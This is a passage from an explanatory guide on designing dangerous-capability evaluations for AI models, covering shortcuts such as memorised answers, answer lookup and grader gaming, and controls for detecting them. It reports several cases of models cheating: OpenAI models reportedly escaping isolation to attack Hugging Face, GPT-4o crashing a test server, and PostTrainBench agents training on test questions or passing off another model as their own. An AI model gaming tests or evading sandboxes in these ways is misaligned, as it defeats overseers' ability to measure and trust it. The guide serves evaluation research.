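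Transcripts also don't show everything that went wrong. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key, but the transcript has no step where it found the key. It had apparently remembered the key from training. Neither the human grader nor the two reviewing models could determine whether this was contamination or fair use of public knowledge. A fault in the scoring program may not appear in the transcript either. And when the task is to find hidden information, ordinary work resembles cheating, so the reviewing models wrongly flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript.

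Network isolation stops an agent from looking up answers online by blocking its access to the internet, or to all but a list of approved sites. But agents also use the internet for legitimate work. In CAISI's logs, they mostly used it to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography challenges. A real attacker could do the same, so a test with no internet access may underestimate the danger. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, and lets agents in its cyber evaluations install software and visit certain approved sites.

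Even a complete block doesn't remove answers that are already in the test environment. The CORE-Bench labels were in the agent's own files, and CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem, because the project histories supplied with the tasks included later changes to the code. Evaluators have to find and remove such leaks before the test. Isolation also doesn't prevent a model from using memorised answers or gaming the grader.

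Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models under test got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Evaluators therefore still need to review transcripts of runs they believe were offline.

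## Which controls rule out which shortcut?

Network isolation blocks answer lookup, but evaluators can't block most shortcuts this way because the clue is in the test item itself or in the model's memory. For these shortcuts, they change the items or run other systems on them, and infer from the scores how the model gets its answers.

### Hiding part of the item

The easiest control to run is a partial-input baseline, such as the options-only scores on WMDP. If a model scores above chance, the part of the item it was shown contains information about the answer. The baseline needs no new items and can reveal cues that nobody suspected.

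A score near chance proves much less, because a cue may depend on two parts of the item together. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code letters to the inference dataset SNLI. An A in the premise and a B in the hypothesis meant "entailment", A with F meant "contradiction", and A with D meant "neutral". They chose the other combinations so that no single letter predicted the label. A model that saw both sentences could get every item right from the letters, but neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline would detect the code.

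The original SNLI has cues of this kind too. A version of BERT given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When Feng and his co-authors also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had been getting wrong. Given the word "camera", for example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children in photo captions tend to smile at the camera. An evaluator should therefore try hiding several different parts of an item, sometimes leaving small pieces of them visible.

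A high baseline isn't conclusive either. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model that sees the whole item may not use the cue.

### Is every correlated word a problem?

The smallest partial input is a single word. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a test of language understanding, no single word should help predict the answer. "Amazing" usually indicates a positive film review, but a competent reader also understands it in a sarcastic or negated sentence. If the word predicts the answer, a program can score well without using the rest of the review.

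They use a simple model to show how such correlations arise. Suppose "amazing" would naturally appear in equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but test writers discard a fraction *r* of the negative ones and write others instead. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then 1/(2 − *r*), or 67% if *r* is one half. Writing more items in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50%. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as their statistical test shows:

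*z* = (*p* − *p*₀)/√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the word's appearances that have a given label, *p*₀ is the share expected by chance, and *n* is the number of times the word appears. With three equally common labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. If a word appears 100 times and 36% of those appearances have the same label, *z* is about 0.6, which could easily happen by chance. If it appears 10,000 times with the same percentage, *z* is about 5.7, far higher than chance would produce even among the 28,000 words in SNLI. Even "for" and "to" are suspect by this standard.

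Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, one of three replies published that year, points out that words are almost never perfectly balanced in real language. Nearly every word would therefore fail the test, and evaluators need knowledge of the subject to pick out the correlations that matter. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the opinion the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it, so the correlation with "pizza" is the one likely to fail elsewhere.

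*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a similar distinction. A model should ignore the name of a film's director, but it has to pay attention to the word "not" without relying on that word alone.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words still leaves shortcuts. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a program can still memorise the pairs, and would then get "not very good" wrong. They argue that balancing every combination of words would remove this shortcut, but also everything else the program could learn from.

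The standard Gardner and his co-authors propose makes sense for a test that tries to isolate language understanding. The replies are more persuasive for a test of expertise. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting, "contamination" may often be the right answer because contamination often ruins real experiments. An expert uses this knowledge, but a model that always answers "contamination" can't troubleshoot. The evaluator can keep the correlation but should include items where contamination is the obvious guess and is wrong.

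### Items where the shortcut gives a different answer

Items like these are diagnostic items, as are the HANS sentences and the word-ending puzzles. A model can answer one correctly, give the answer the shortcut predicts, or make some other mistake. The *shortcut rate* is the share of answers that match the shortcut's prediction. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that follows the shortcut from one that makes other mistakes.

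In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the training data of small models that learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and measured how often the models gave the shortcut's answer. In one version, an intermediate result always equalled the final answer, so a model could copy it. After they broke that link, accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of the answers matched the value the model would have copied. Across six planted shortcuts, this rate ranged from 69.7% to 99.3%. Evaluators need to compare the rate with chance, since a model that guesses among four options will choose the shortcut's answer 25% of the time.

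A low shortcut rate can also mislead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines tests in which a model, called a judge, reads the log of a failed agent run and identifies the step where the mistake occurred. In one benchmark, the mistakes had been inserted artificially. In one agent's logs, this caused the agent's written reasoning to stop after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the mistake in 310 of 311 logs. Small judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these logs scored nearly 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1.

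They then added plausible reasoning to every step after the mistake, so the reasoning now continued to the end of the log. GPT-4.1 lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99. But at most 8.4% of the previously correct answers moved to the final step, which the simple rule would have picked. The judges evidently depended on where the reasoning stopped, but they weren't following exactly that rule. The shortcut rate can only detect the rule the evaluator has in mind, so a large loss of accuracy matters even when the rate is low.

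The added text might have made the task harder for some other reason. To check, Xu and Gao gave it to one of the judges before fine-tuning, and that judge lost only 4.5 points.

Evaluators can also get diagnostic items without writing any, by keeping those that a cue-only program gets wrong. O'Brien and colleagues made their robust set of WMDP questions in a similar way. On another benchmark of agent logs, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one step at a time each located 82 of 163 mistakes, but only 36 were the same. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed, or 57%, so it was clearly doing something the classifier couldn't. This approach doesn't work if the cue solves almost everything, as in the first benchmark, where it would have left a single log.

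### Rewriting items without changing what they test

A matched variant tests the same capability as the original item but removes the suspected shortcut. Rewording an item can reveal that a model relies on word matching, and changing its numbers can reveal that the model remembered the answer. If the variants are as hard as the originals, a lower score on them is evidence of a shortcut.

Suppose a model answers 200 items and their 200 variants, and gets 70% of the originals and 55% of the variants right. It gets both versions right in 100 pairs and both wrong in 50. In 40 pairs it gets only the original right, and in 10 only the variant. Let *b* be 40, *c* be 10 and *n* be 200. Then

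difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 15 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(50 − 4.5)/200 ≈ 3.4 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.6 points, so the drop is probably between 8 and 22 points.

An evaluator who treated the two sets as independent samples would get a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200), or 4.8 points, and a margin of about 9.4. That margin is too wide because the calculation doesn't account for the tendency of hard items to be hard in both versions. With the same number of mismatched pairs, a drop of 8 points would be significant in the paired analysis but not in the independent-samples analysis.

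*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), such controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller.

### What if the score doesn't drop?

A non-significant difference can't show that a model is *not* using a shortcut, because a small test can easily miss a real drop in accuracy. Suppose there are only 100 pairs, and the model gets only the original right in 8 and only the variant right in 4. The drop is 4 points, with a margin of error of 6.7 points, so it isn't significant, but the true drop could still be almost 11 points.

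An *equivalence margin* solves this problem. Before the test, the evaluator chooses the largest acceptable drop, such as 5 points. The evaluator then checks whether the data rule out a drop that large, and in the example with 100 pairs they don't.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for how many pairs such a test needs. The paper is about whether a compressed model performs as well as the original, but the statistics are the same:

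*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d*/*m*)²

Here *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of discordant pairs, those where the model gets only one version right. The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of passing the test if the true difference is zero. With a 5-point margin and 10% discordant pairs, the formula gives 248 pairs.

That is a minimum. If the true drop is 2 points, the test needs about 690 pairs to distinguish it from a drop of 5 points. If 25% of the pairs are discordant, as in the example with 200 pairs, the test needs about 620 pairs even with no true drop.

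The formula also covers only one direction. Singh uses it for claims that a score neither falls nor rises by more than the margin, but such claims require the data to pass two tests, so 248 pairs would give a power of only about 60%, and 80% would take around 340. The one-sided version is usually right for detecting a shortcut, because removing a shortcut should lower the score.

Few people set a margin in advance. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no stated margin in any of them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing one by reporting the tightest margin the data support. In the example with 100 pairs, that is 4 + 1.645 × 3.4, or about 9.7 points. Readers can then judge whether a possible drop of that size would affect their decision.

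A large test can have the opposite problem and find differences too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on 900 matched pairs of English and Korean puzzles. Four models showed a statistically significant difference, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the study's 10-point margin. That margin would be too wide, though, for a model scoring 5 points below the level that triggers a safeguard.

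A small overall difference can also hide large changes that cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on maths problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems, one version was right and the other wrong. Similarly, if rewriting makes some items easier and others harder, the average may stay the same even though the model relies on a shortcut for some of them. Evaluators should therefore report the number of discordant pairs (items the model gets right in only one of the two wordings) as well as the difference in scores.

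### When a variant changes too much or too little

A variant of a test may be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Joshi and his co-authors tested RoBERTa on two sets of sentence pairs in which most or all of the words overlapped but the premise did not entail the hypothesis. RoBERTa got 56.2% right on HANS and 93.6% on pairs from MultiNLI. The word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer on both sets, so it can't by itself explain the difference. HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably".

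Neither score measures only RoBERTa's use of the shortcut. The HANS score overstates it if RoBERTa didn't understand the constructions. The MultiNLI score may understate it, because many of the exceptions in MultiNLI's training data contain a negation that a crude rule could detect.

Evaluators can check whether the variant is harder than the original by giving both to people, or to a strong model that they have reason to think doesn't use the shortcut. If the tested model's score drops by 15 points on the variant and experts' scores drop by 5, only about 10 points need another explanation. This check fails when experts get nearly everything right on both versions, because the variant could be harder without lowering their scores.

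A variant can also leave the cue in place. In the agent logs, the wording of the faulty step revealed the mistake, so Xu and Gao had a language model paraphrase that step and, as a control, the step before it. Their one-step classifier still found the mistake in 273 of 285 paraphrased logs, so most of the cue had survived. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, but this doesn't show that it hadn't relied on the wording. Running a cue-only program on the variants is an easy way to check whether the rewriting removed the cue.

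Some evaluators test models on a different dataset for the same task instead of writing variants. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this approach with models trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They ranked the models by accuracy on SQuAD and on several other datasets, and separately by how little each model relied on five known shortcuts. The correlation between the accuracy and shortcut rankings (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was 0.09 for NaturalQuestions and 0.25 for SearchQA, compared with 0.70 for SQuAD itself.

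A good score on an unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence against a shortcut unless someone has checked that the shortcut fails there, because different datasets can share the same shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. The correlation between accuracy and reliance on shortcuts also depended heavily on the dataset. It was above 0.8 for TriviaQA and 0.70 for SQuAD, though the SQuAD figure may be somewhat inflated because both measurements used the same SQuAD items.

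### Reversing the answer

If every item in a test has the same kind of right answer, a model can pass by always choosing that kind. For example, if a troubleshooting test shows only flawed protocols and asks whether each will work, a model that always answers "no" gets full marks. *Contrast pairs* prevent this by adding a second version of each item, with a small change that reverses the answer. In this test, the second version would be the same protocol with the flaw corrected.

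Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found that a model's constant preference for one answer can have a large effect. Their starting point, a question that spread on social media in February 2026, was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get your car washed. Most models said "walk", although the car has to be there. But a model that says "drive" may just prefer driving, without having considered where the car needs to be. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card separates the two explanations, because that trip doesn't require the car.

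The researchers wrote 100 pairs like this. In one version, an unstated constraint rules out the easy option. The other version removes the constraint with a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. They defined *selectivity* as

*S* = *p*(cautious answer with the constraint) − *p*(cautious answer without it)

A model that always gives the cautious answer gets 100% on the items with the constraint but has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy of ten models on those items, almost 100%. But it also gave the cautious answer to 18% of the items without the constraint, so its selectivity was 0.82, the fourth highest. GPT-5.4 got 92% on the items with the constraint and gave the cautious answer to 31% of those without it, so its selectivity was 0.61. All ten models scored 4.3 to 11.1 points higher on the constrained items alone than on both versions together.

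Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer and the pair passed several other checks. This left 100 of the 141 candidate pairs. The team had made an earlier set of rewrites without these rules, and only 4 of the 100 pairs audited from that set differed by a small enough edit.

Grading can also undo the benefit of the pairs. When the researchers gave a grading model the constraint for both versions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained items as wrong. A grader given only the question, the correct answer and the response made no mistakes in 480 cases.

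The edits can become a cue. Suppose the answer is "yes" in 80% of the original items that contain a certain word, and the evaluator keeps the word but reverses every answer. The answer is then "no" in 80% of the edited items that contain it. Scoring both sets together balances that word, but not the words the evaluator changed to reverse the answers. Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that change the answer about half the time. They derived this from assumptions they admit are unrealistic, but two sets of edited items fit the prediction. Most word correlations disappeared from a set of yes/no questions where the edits changed the answer slightly less than half the time, but they persisted in a set of film reviews where every edit changed the answer.

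Similar problems arise when a language model writes the questions, because the wording may hint at the answer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a tool that tests whether agents use the right evidence from company records, and the tool includes several precautions. A typical question is whether anyone wrote a report after a certain incident. The model that words the question never sees the correct answer. The software rejects any question that contains the answer, a record's identifier or a leading phrase, and after repeated failures it uses a fixed neutral template. The software also balances cases where the report exists with cases where it doesn't, and limits how many questions concern the same person. Such a filter could miss subtler hints, so it is still worth running a partial-input baseline on the finished questions.

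### Testing systems whose ability is known

The controls so far change the items, but evaluators can also give the same items to different systems. A negative control is a system known to lack the target capability. If it does well, the test can be passed without that capability. A positive control is a system known to have the capability. If it does badly, a low score from another model is little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

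Negative controls can be very simple. Before CAISI tested any model on its hacking task, a short script that sent random data to the server would have revealed the fault that GPT-4o later exploited.

For a knowledge test, a natural negative control is a model trained without the relevant texts, such as the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues built. But a small model of this kind may also lack the skill to use a subtle cue, so its low score doesn't show that a stronger model couldn't use the cue. A better negative control lacks the capability but is good at finding shortcuts. Xu and Gao's one-step classifier, for example, couldn't compare steps but still found the mistake in all 311 logs.

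*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same idea to a test of behaviour rather than capability, meant to detect changes in tendencies such as seeking extra resources or complying with harmful requests. The negative control compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. For positive controls, Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, so the amount of change was known.

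Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour shifted as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, showed no shift until the share reached 90%, but it shifted steadily when its reasoning was switched off. Without the positive controls, an evaluator who tested Qwen only with reasoning on could have concluded that the training had changed nothing. Controls therefore need to cover every setting people will use the model in.

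A similar check for a knowledge test would be to teach a model a quarter, then half, then all of the relevant facts. If its score doesn't rise in proportion, the test is also measuring something else.

### Disabling the suspected mechanism

Evaluators can test for copying by ablating the attention heads that copy answers, but the results are hard to interpret. The score may stay the same because other heads take over the copying, as the experiments on induction heads showed. It may drop even if the model wasn't copying the answer, because the ablated heads may also help it process the question.

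When evaluators can't access a model's internals, they can replace part of the input and see how the answer changes. Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the goal in the car-wash question to see which had more influence on the answer. The distance had more influence in every model, but how much more depended on the replacement text. Replacing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as replacing the goal when the new text contradicted the original, and 1.2 to 19 times as much when it was neutral. They therefore relied only on the direction of the result.

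A cleaner method is to train a model without access to the cue. In their arithmetic experiments, Yang and colleagues trained models that saw only the current step of the calculation, which hid the planted shortcuts. These models got between 86.0% and 99.7% of the altered items right, while the models that saw everything got at most 14.7%. The altered items were therefore solvable, and the other models did badly because they saw the cue. Evaluators can rarely afford to train a large model this way, and they can't use the method on a model that someone else has already trained.

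### Choosing a control

The table lists the main shortcuts, the controls most likely to detect each one, and how those controls can fail. Positive controls are useful in every case, because a test that a capable system fails can't show that another model lacks the capability.

| Shortcut | Controls that can detect it | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | Diagnostic items where the closest match is wrong; reworded variants | The new items may be harder, or the rewording may leave the cue in place |
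| Copying from the prompt | Diagnostic items where copying gives the wrong answer; deleting the text the model could copy; ablation | Other text may supply the same answer; other heads may take over |
| Recalling an association instead of working through the steps | Hiding part of the question; variants with invented facts | Models may fail to use invented facts for unrelated reasons |
| Cues in the answer options | Options-only baseline; removing the options | A cue may depend on the question and options together; some questions make no sense without options |
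| Constant preference for one kind of answer | Contrast pairs | The edit may become a cue; the grader may apply the wrong rule to one version |
| Remembering test items | New items of equal difficulty; variants with new numbers | The new items may be harder, or may leak later |
| Answer lookup | Network isolation; transcript review | The answer may be in the agent's own files; reviewers miss some cases |
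| Grader gaming | Negative controls that do no real work; transcript review | The model may find a trick that the controls don't try |

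## Does a shortcut matter if the harm would be the same?

These controls can show that a model took a shortcut, but the evaluator still has to decide whether a task solved that way should count toward the score. For a dangerous capability, there is a good case for counting it. If a thief uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital loses the same records whether the model worked out the attack or remembered it from a security blog. An evaluator who excludes every task whose solution the model could have remembered might report that a dangerous model is harmless.

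Memorised knowledge can be very useful to an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early study in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of software flaws that were public but unpatched. Even if the agent had recalled some of those attacks from memory, they would still have worked on any real system with the same flaw. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) warns that malicious training can put a model's memorised facts to harmful use.

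Some benchmarks exclude methods that a real attacker would use. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. To capture the flag, an agent has to run code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. A second agent then reviews the attempt and rejects it if the first agent used an easier flaw or reproduced a public exploit.

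A shortcut still matters because test tasks stand in for other cases. Evaluators test a model on a practice server because they worry it could break into systems it hasn't seen. A method that works only on the published task won't work on those systems. CAISI describes this as a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test.

Both sides can be right, because some remembered attacks work on real systems and others don't. If a remembered attack works on every system the evaluator is worried about, recalling it doesn't count as a shortcut for the evaluator's purposes.

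### Would an attacker have the same route?

CAISI counts a solution as contaminated if the agent used information beyond what the evaluator intended and "what would be available in the realistic setting". This suggests that a route to the answer should count towards a dangerous capability if it also exists in the threat scenario, meaning the attacker, target and resources the test is supposed to represent.

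Remembering a known flaw often meets this criterion, because people take time to install security updates. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and gave them the code that fixed each flaw. Real attackers can read the fixes too. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw against the deployed version, even if the flaw is already public. Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code through 18 of the 41 flaws. Even if it remembered parts of a published exploit, the result would still show a danger to people with outdated browsers.

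A remembered exploit must be older than the model's training data, so the owners of vulnerable systems have had time to update them. A high score from memory is therefore evidence of danger to neglected systems, but it provides little evidence about well-maintained ones or undiscovered flaws.

Suppose a model exploits 40 of 100 known flaws, 25 by remembering a published exploit and 15 by building its own. Against systems that still have these flaws, its success rate is 40%. Memory won't help with new flaws, so the evaluator has to estimate how many of the 25 the model could have exploited without remembering the answer. It exploited 15 of the other 75, or 20%. If the 25 were as hard as those 75, its success rate on new flaws would also be about 20%.

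An evaluator could also consider how many real systems still have each flaw. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for harmful requests, multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. If 5% of systems still have a certain flaw, a remembered exploit would work on one randomly chosen system in 20. But attackers can scan the internet for vulnerable systems, and 5% of a widely used program's installations could be thousands of machines.

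The same criterion applies to the CVE-Bench run in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it had apparently memorised. If real installations often keep that key, the model's memory of it is part of the danger, but if only the test server used it, the run should not count.

Looking up a competition write-up has no equivalent in a real attack, because nobody publishes a walkthrough of a particular company's network. An attacker could, however, look up the documentation for the company's software.

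When CAISI revised its rules for CVE-Bench, it had to decide what information agents could look up. The old rules barred them from looking up any additional information about the flaw. The new rules let them download the program's source code, as human researchers often do, but not detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. The ban on exploit code makes sense if the test uses known flaws as a proxy for new ones, but less sense if the threat is an attacker using known flaws, who could download the same code.

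GPT-4o's crashing of a server with random data shows that the criterion isn't enough by itself. An attacker who only wanted to take a website offline could try the same thing, so the route exists in the threat scenario. But it takes one simple command, so the attacker hardly needs a model for it. An evaluator therefore also has to ask how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do. A model that finds a published exploit and adapts it to a particular system may help a novice a great deal but an expert very little.

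### When the shortcut is a stronger model

The criterion is harder to apply to AI research, a capability that developers watch because models that improve other models could speed up AI development. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this work. An agent gets a small base model (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It has to train the model to score as high as possible on one of seven benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and health advice.

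In the paper's March 2026 results, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models scored 51.1%. Without any training, the base models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

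Some agents broke the rules. One trained its model on all the GPQA test questions, repeated ten times, and another submitted a developer's finished model as its own work. Training on the test questions shouldn't count, because it would not make a model better at anything else. A reviewing model checks for such violations, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

*What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by shash42, argues that *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a shortcut even though the benchmark's rules allow it. Reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model is difficult with one chip and ten hours, but the agent can download a stronger model's written reasoning and train on that. According to the essay, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two best models on the benchmark at the time, did this in most runs. A large part of the score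 then depends on finding a good recent model to learn from, which a company can't do if it is trying to build a model better than any in existence.

Rank and colleagues, by contrast, designed the benchmark to capture distillation, reinforcement learning and new methods. They expected that matching the official versions would probably require one of these. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that distillation is common in the training of that year's frontier models, including in its original form, where a large model teaches a smaller one. An agent that is good at distillation could therefore do useful work at a leading AI company, even though copying a stronger model can't produce the first model of a new generation.

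Whether distillation should count depends on the threat scenario. Distillation is an obvious way for a company with weaker models to catch up, so the score should include it if that is the concern. But if the concern is that AI systems could keep improving on the best existing model without human help, a score that includes distillation overstates the danger. To test for that ability, an evaluator could forbid training data from any model stronger than the one the agent started with.

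Scores on the benchmark have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Better research skills could explain the improvement, but so could better models to distil from. A version of the test without stronger models to distil from would help to distinguish between these explanations.

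### Which mistake costs more?

In borderline cases, the evaluator should consider how the score will be used. Developers often set capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as capabilities at which they consider extra safety measures necessary. They may use a test to show that a model is below a threshold, or to decide when to add those measures.

If the developer wants to declare a model safe, the worse mistake is to dismiss a real capability, so the evaluator should leave in doubtful shortcuts, such as remembering or looking up the answer. Failure is better evidence of safety if the model had these shortcuts available than if the evaluator had removed them.

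If a high score triggers safeguards, leaving the doubtful routes in may cause a false alarm. The developer might delay a useful model or block security researchers from using it for legitimate work. These costs are real, but the developer can usually reverse the decision later. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards and *L* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does. Adding them is worthwhile when

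*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. An evaluator could be 90% sure that a high score came from a shortcut and still recommend safeguards.

In practice, nobody knows *C* and *L* precisely, and people disagree about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about audit thresholds, where some people would rather accept unnecessary audits and others would rather risk missing a dangerous system. The company that pays for a delay may not be the one harmed by an attack.

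The advice to leave doubtful routes in also doesn't apply when a test measures a safeguard, because a cue can make a useless safeguard look effective, as in the opening section's example.

### Are capability scores lower bounds?

Developers often can't get a model's best performance in a test. The agent program may be poor, the time limit may be too short, or the model may refuse to help. *Elicitation* means finding the tools, prompts and training that bring out what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that evaluations can measure when a model reaches a dangerous threshold if elicitation is good enough.

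Elicitation is never perfect, and weak elicitation lowers scores, so developers may describe their scores as lower bounds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its results on hacking challenges this way, noting that better elicitation or agent programs could raise them substantially. But shortcuts raise scores, so a result may be above or below the model's true capability.

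Suppose a model could solve 50% of a test's tasks with ideal elicitation, but the evaluator's setup gets it to solve only 60% of those, or 30% of the test. If a shortcut works on 10% of the remaining tasks, the score is 30 + 7 = 37%, which is still a lower bound on the model's true ability of 50%. If the shortcut works on 40% of the remaining tasks, the score is 30 + 28 = 58%, which overstates that ability.

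When the model is weak, a much smaller shortcut is enough to make the score overstate its capability. If the model could solve only 10% of the tasks, it would solve 6% under the same setup. A shortcut that works on 5% of the remaining tasks would raise the score to 10.7%, which is above the true capability. Evaluators can't assume that the two errors cancel out, because they have different causes. One change to the setup can also affect both errors. For example, giving an agent a web browser may help it do its best work and also let it look up the answer.

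When OpenAI gave the fine-tuned hacking model a browser, it blocked websites with write-ups or source code for its challenges. That made it harder for the model to look up answers, but the challenges were public, so the model may have remembered solutions from training. Whether OpenAI's scores are lower bounds depends on how often it did so.

Even a true lower bound can't show that a model is safe. A model that solves at least 30% of the tasks might solve 80% with better tools. OpenAI wanted to show that gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and modify, fell short of OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, so it had to estimate the model's best performance. It trained one version to comply with harmful requests and practise on hacking challenges, as a well-resourced attacker might. On professional-level challenges, this version scored three percentage points below OpenAI's o3, which was also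 below the threshold.

OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where an attack takes several steps. No model completed any of them, even with hints. Shortcuts can't have inflated a score of zero, so the main remaining doubt is whether better elicitation would have produced a success. This result is clearer evidence against a dangerous capability than the score on the hacking challenges.

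### When should copying and recall get their own score?

Copying and retrieval are useful abilities in themselves. Someone following a dangerous procedure from scientific papers would benefit from a model that could find the right passage and copy the quantities exactly. The induction heads that can help a model pass a reading test without understanding the text can also help it reproduce a long command accurately. If the threat is a novice using published information, an evaluation that excluded these abilities would understate the danger.

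A separate score is the better choice when a route exists in some threat scenarios but not in others. OpenAI's biology evaluations come close to this. One of them, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, has 108 questions based on published laboratory protocols with a serious error added. A model that remembers the original may spot the error by comparison. That would also help a real person following the published version, so recall is relevant.

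A model that relies on recalling published protocols would help much less with an unpublished one. OpenAI therefore built another test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories, with three questions about each. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientists had to significantly change at least several steps. If a model did well on ProtocolQA but badly on TroubleshootingBench, the danger it poses might depend mainly on how dangerous published protocols are.

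A model's scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench aren't directly comparable, because the tests may differ in difficulty. The median expert scored 42% on ProtocolQA, while even the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. The models OpenAI tested scored below both figures. An evaluator should therefore compare the model with experts on each test.

An outside reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the threshold decision because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would have left a major gap. That seems right, since an imperfect test of a relevant ability can be useful as long as its score is kept separate.

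ExploitGym could also report separate scores, because it first records whether an agent captured the flag and then judges how. The count of all captures would be more relevant to outdated systems with several known flaws, while the count of approved captures would be more relevant to skill at exploiting a given flaw. Mythos Preview had 157 approved captures and GPT-5.5 had 120. Publishing both counts would let readers choose the one that fits their threat scenario, much as METR's three scoring rules let them see the effect of cheating.

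Evaluators should still exclude passes achieved by a route that exists only in the test, such as choosing the longest option or editing the scoring program's files. Scoring these passes separately might help evaluators repair the test, but it wouldn't measure what an attacker could do. Recall is harder to score separately than lookup because it usually leaves no trace in a transcript, so the evaluator would need to test the model on newly discovered flaws as well as known ones.

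## How should a dangerous-capability evaluation be designed and reported?

An evaluator who wants to separate skill from recall has to plan for it before testing the model, because the evidence comes from extra items and extra runs. People also judge what should count as a pass more fairly when they don't yet know the result. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim and the decision that depends on it. "The model is good at hacking" is too vague to test. "The model can break into small networks with unfamiliar flaws" makes it clear that a remembered solution shouldn't count.
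2. List the cheapest ways to pass without the target capability. It helps to imagine someone with no skill in the subject who has a search engine, or a script that sends the server random data.
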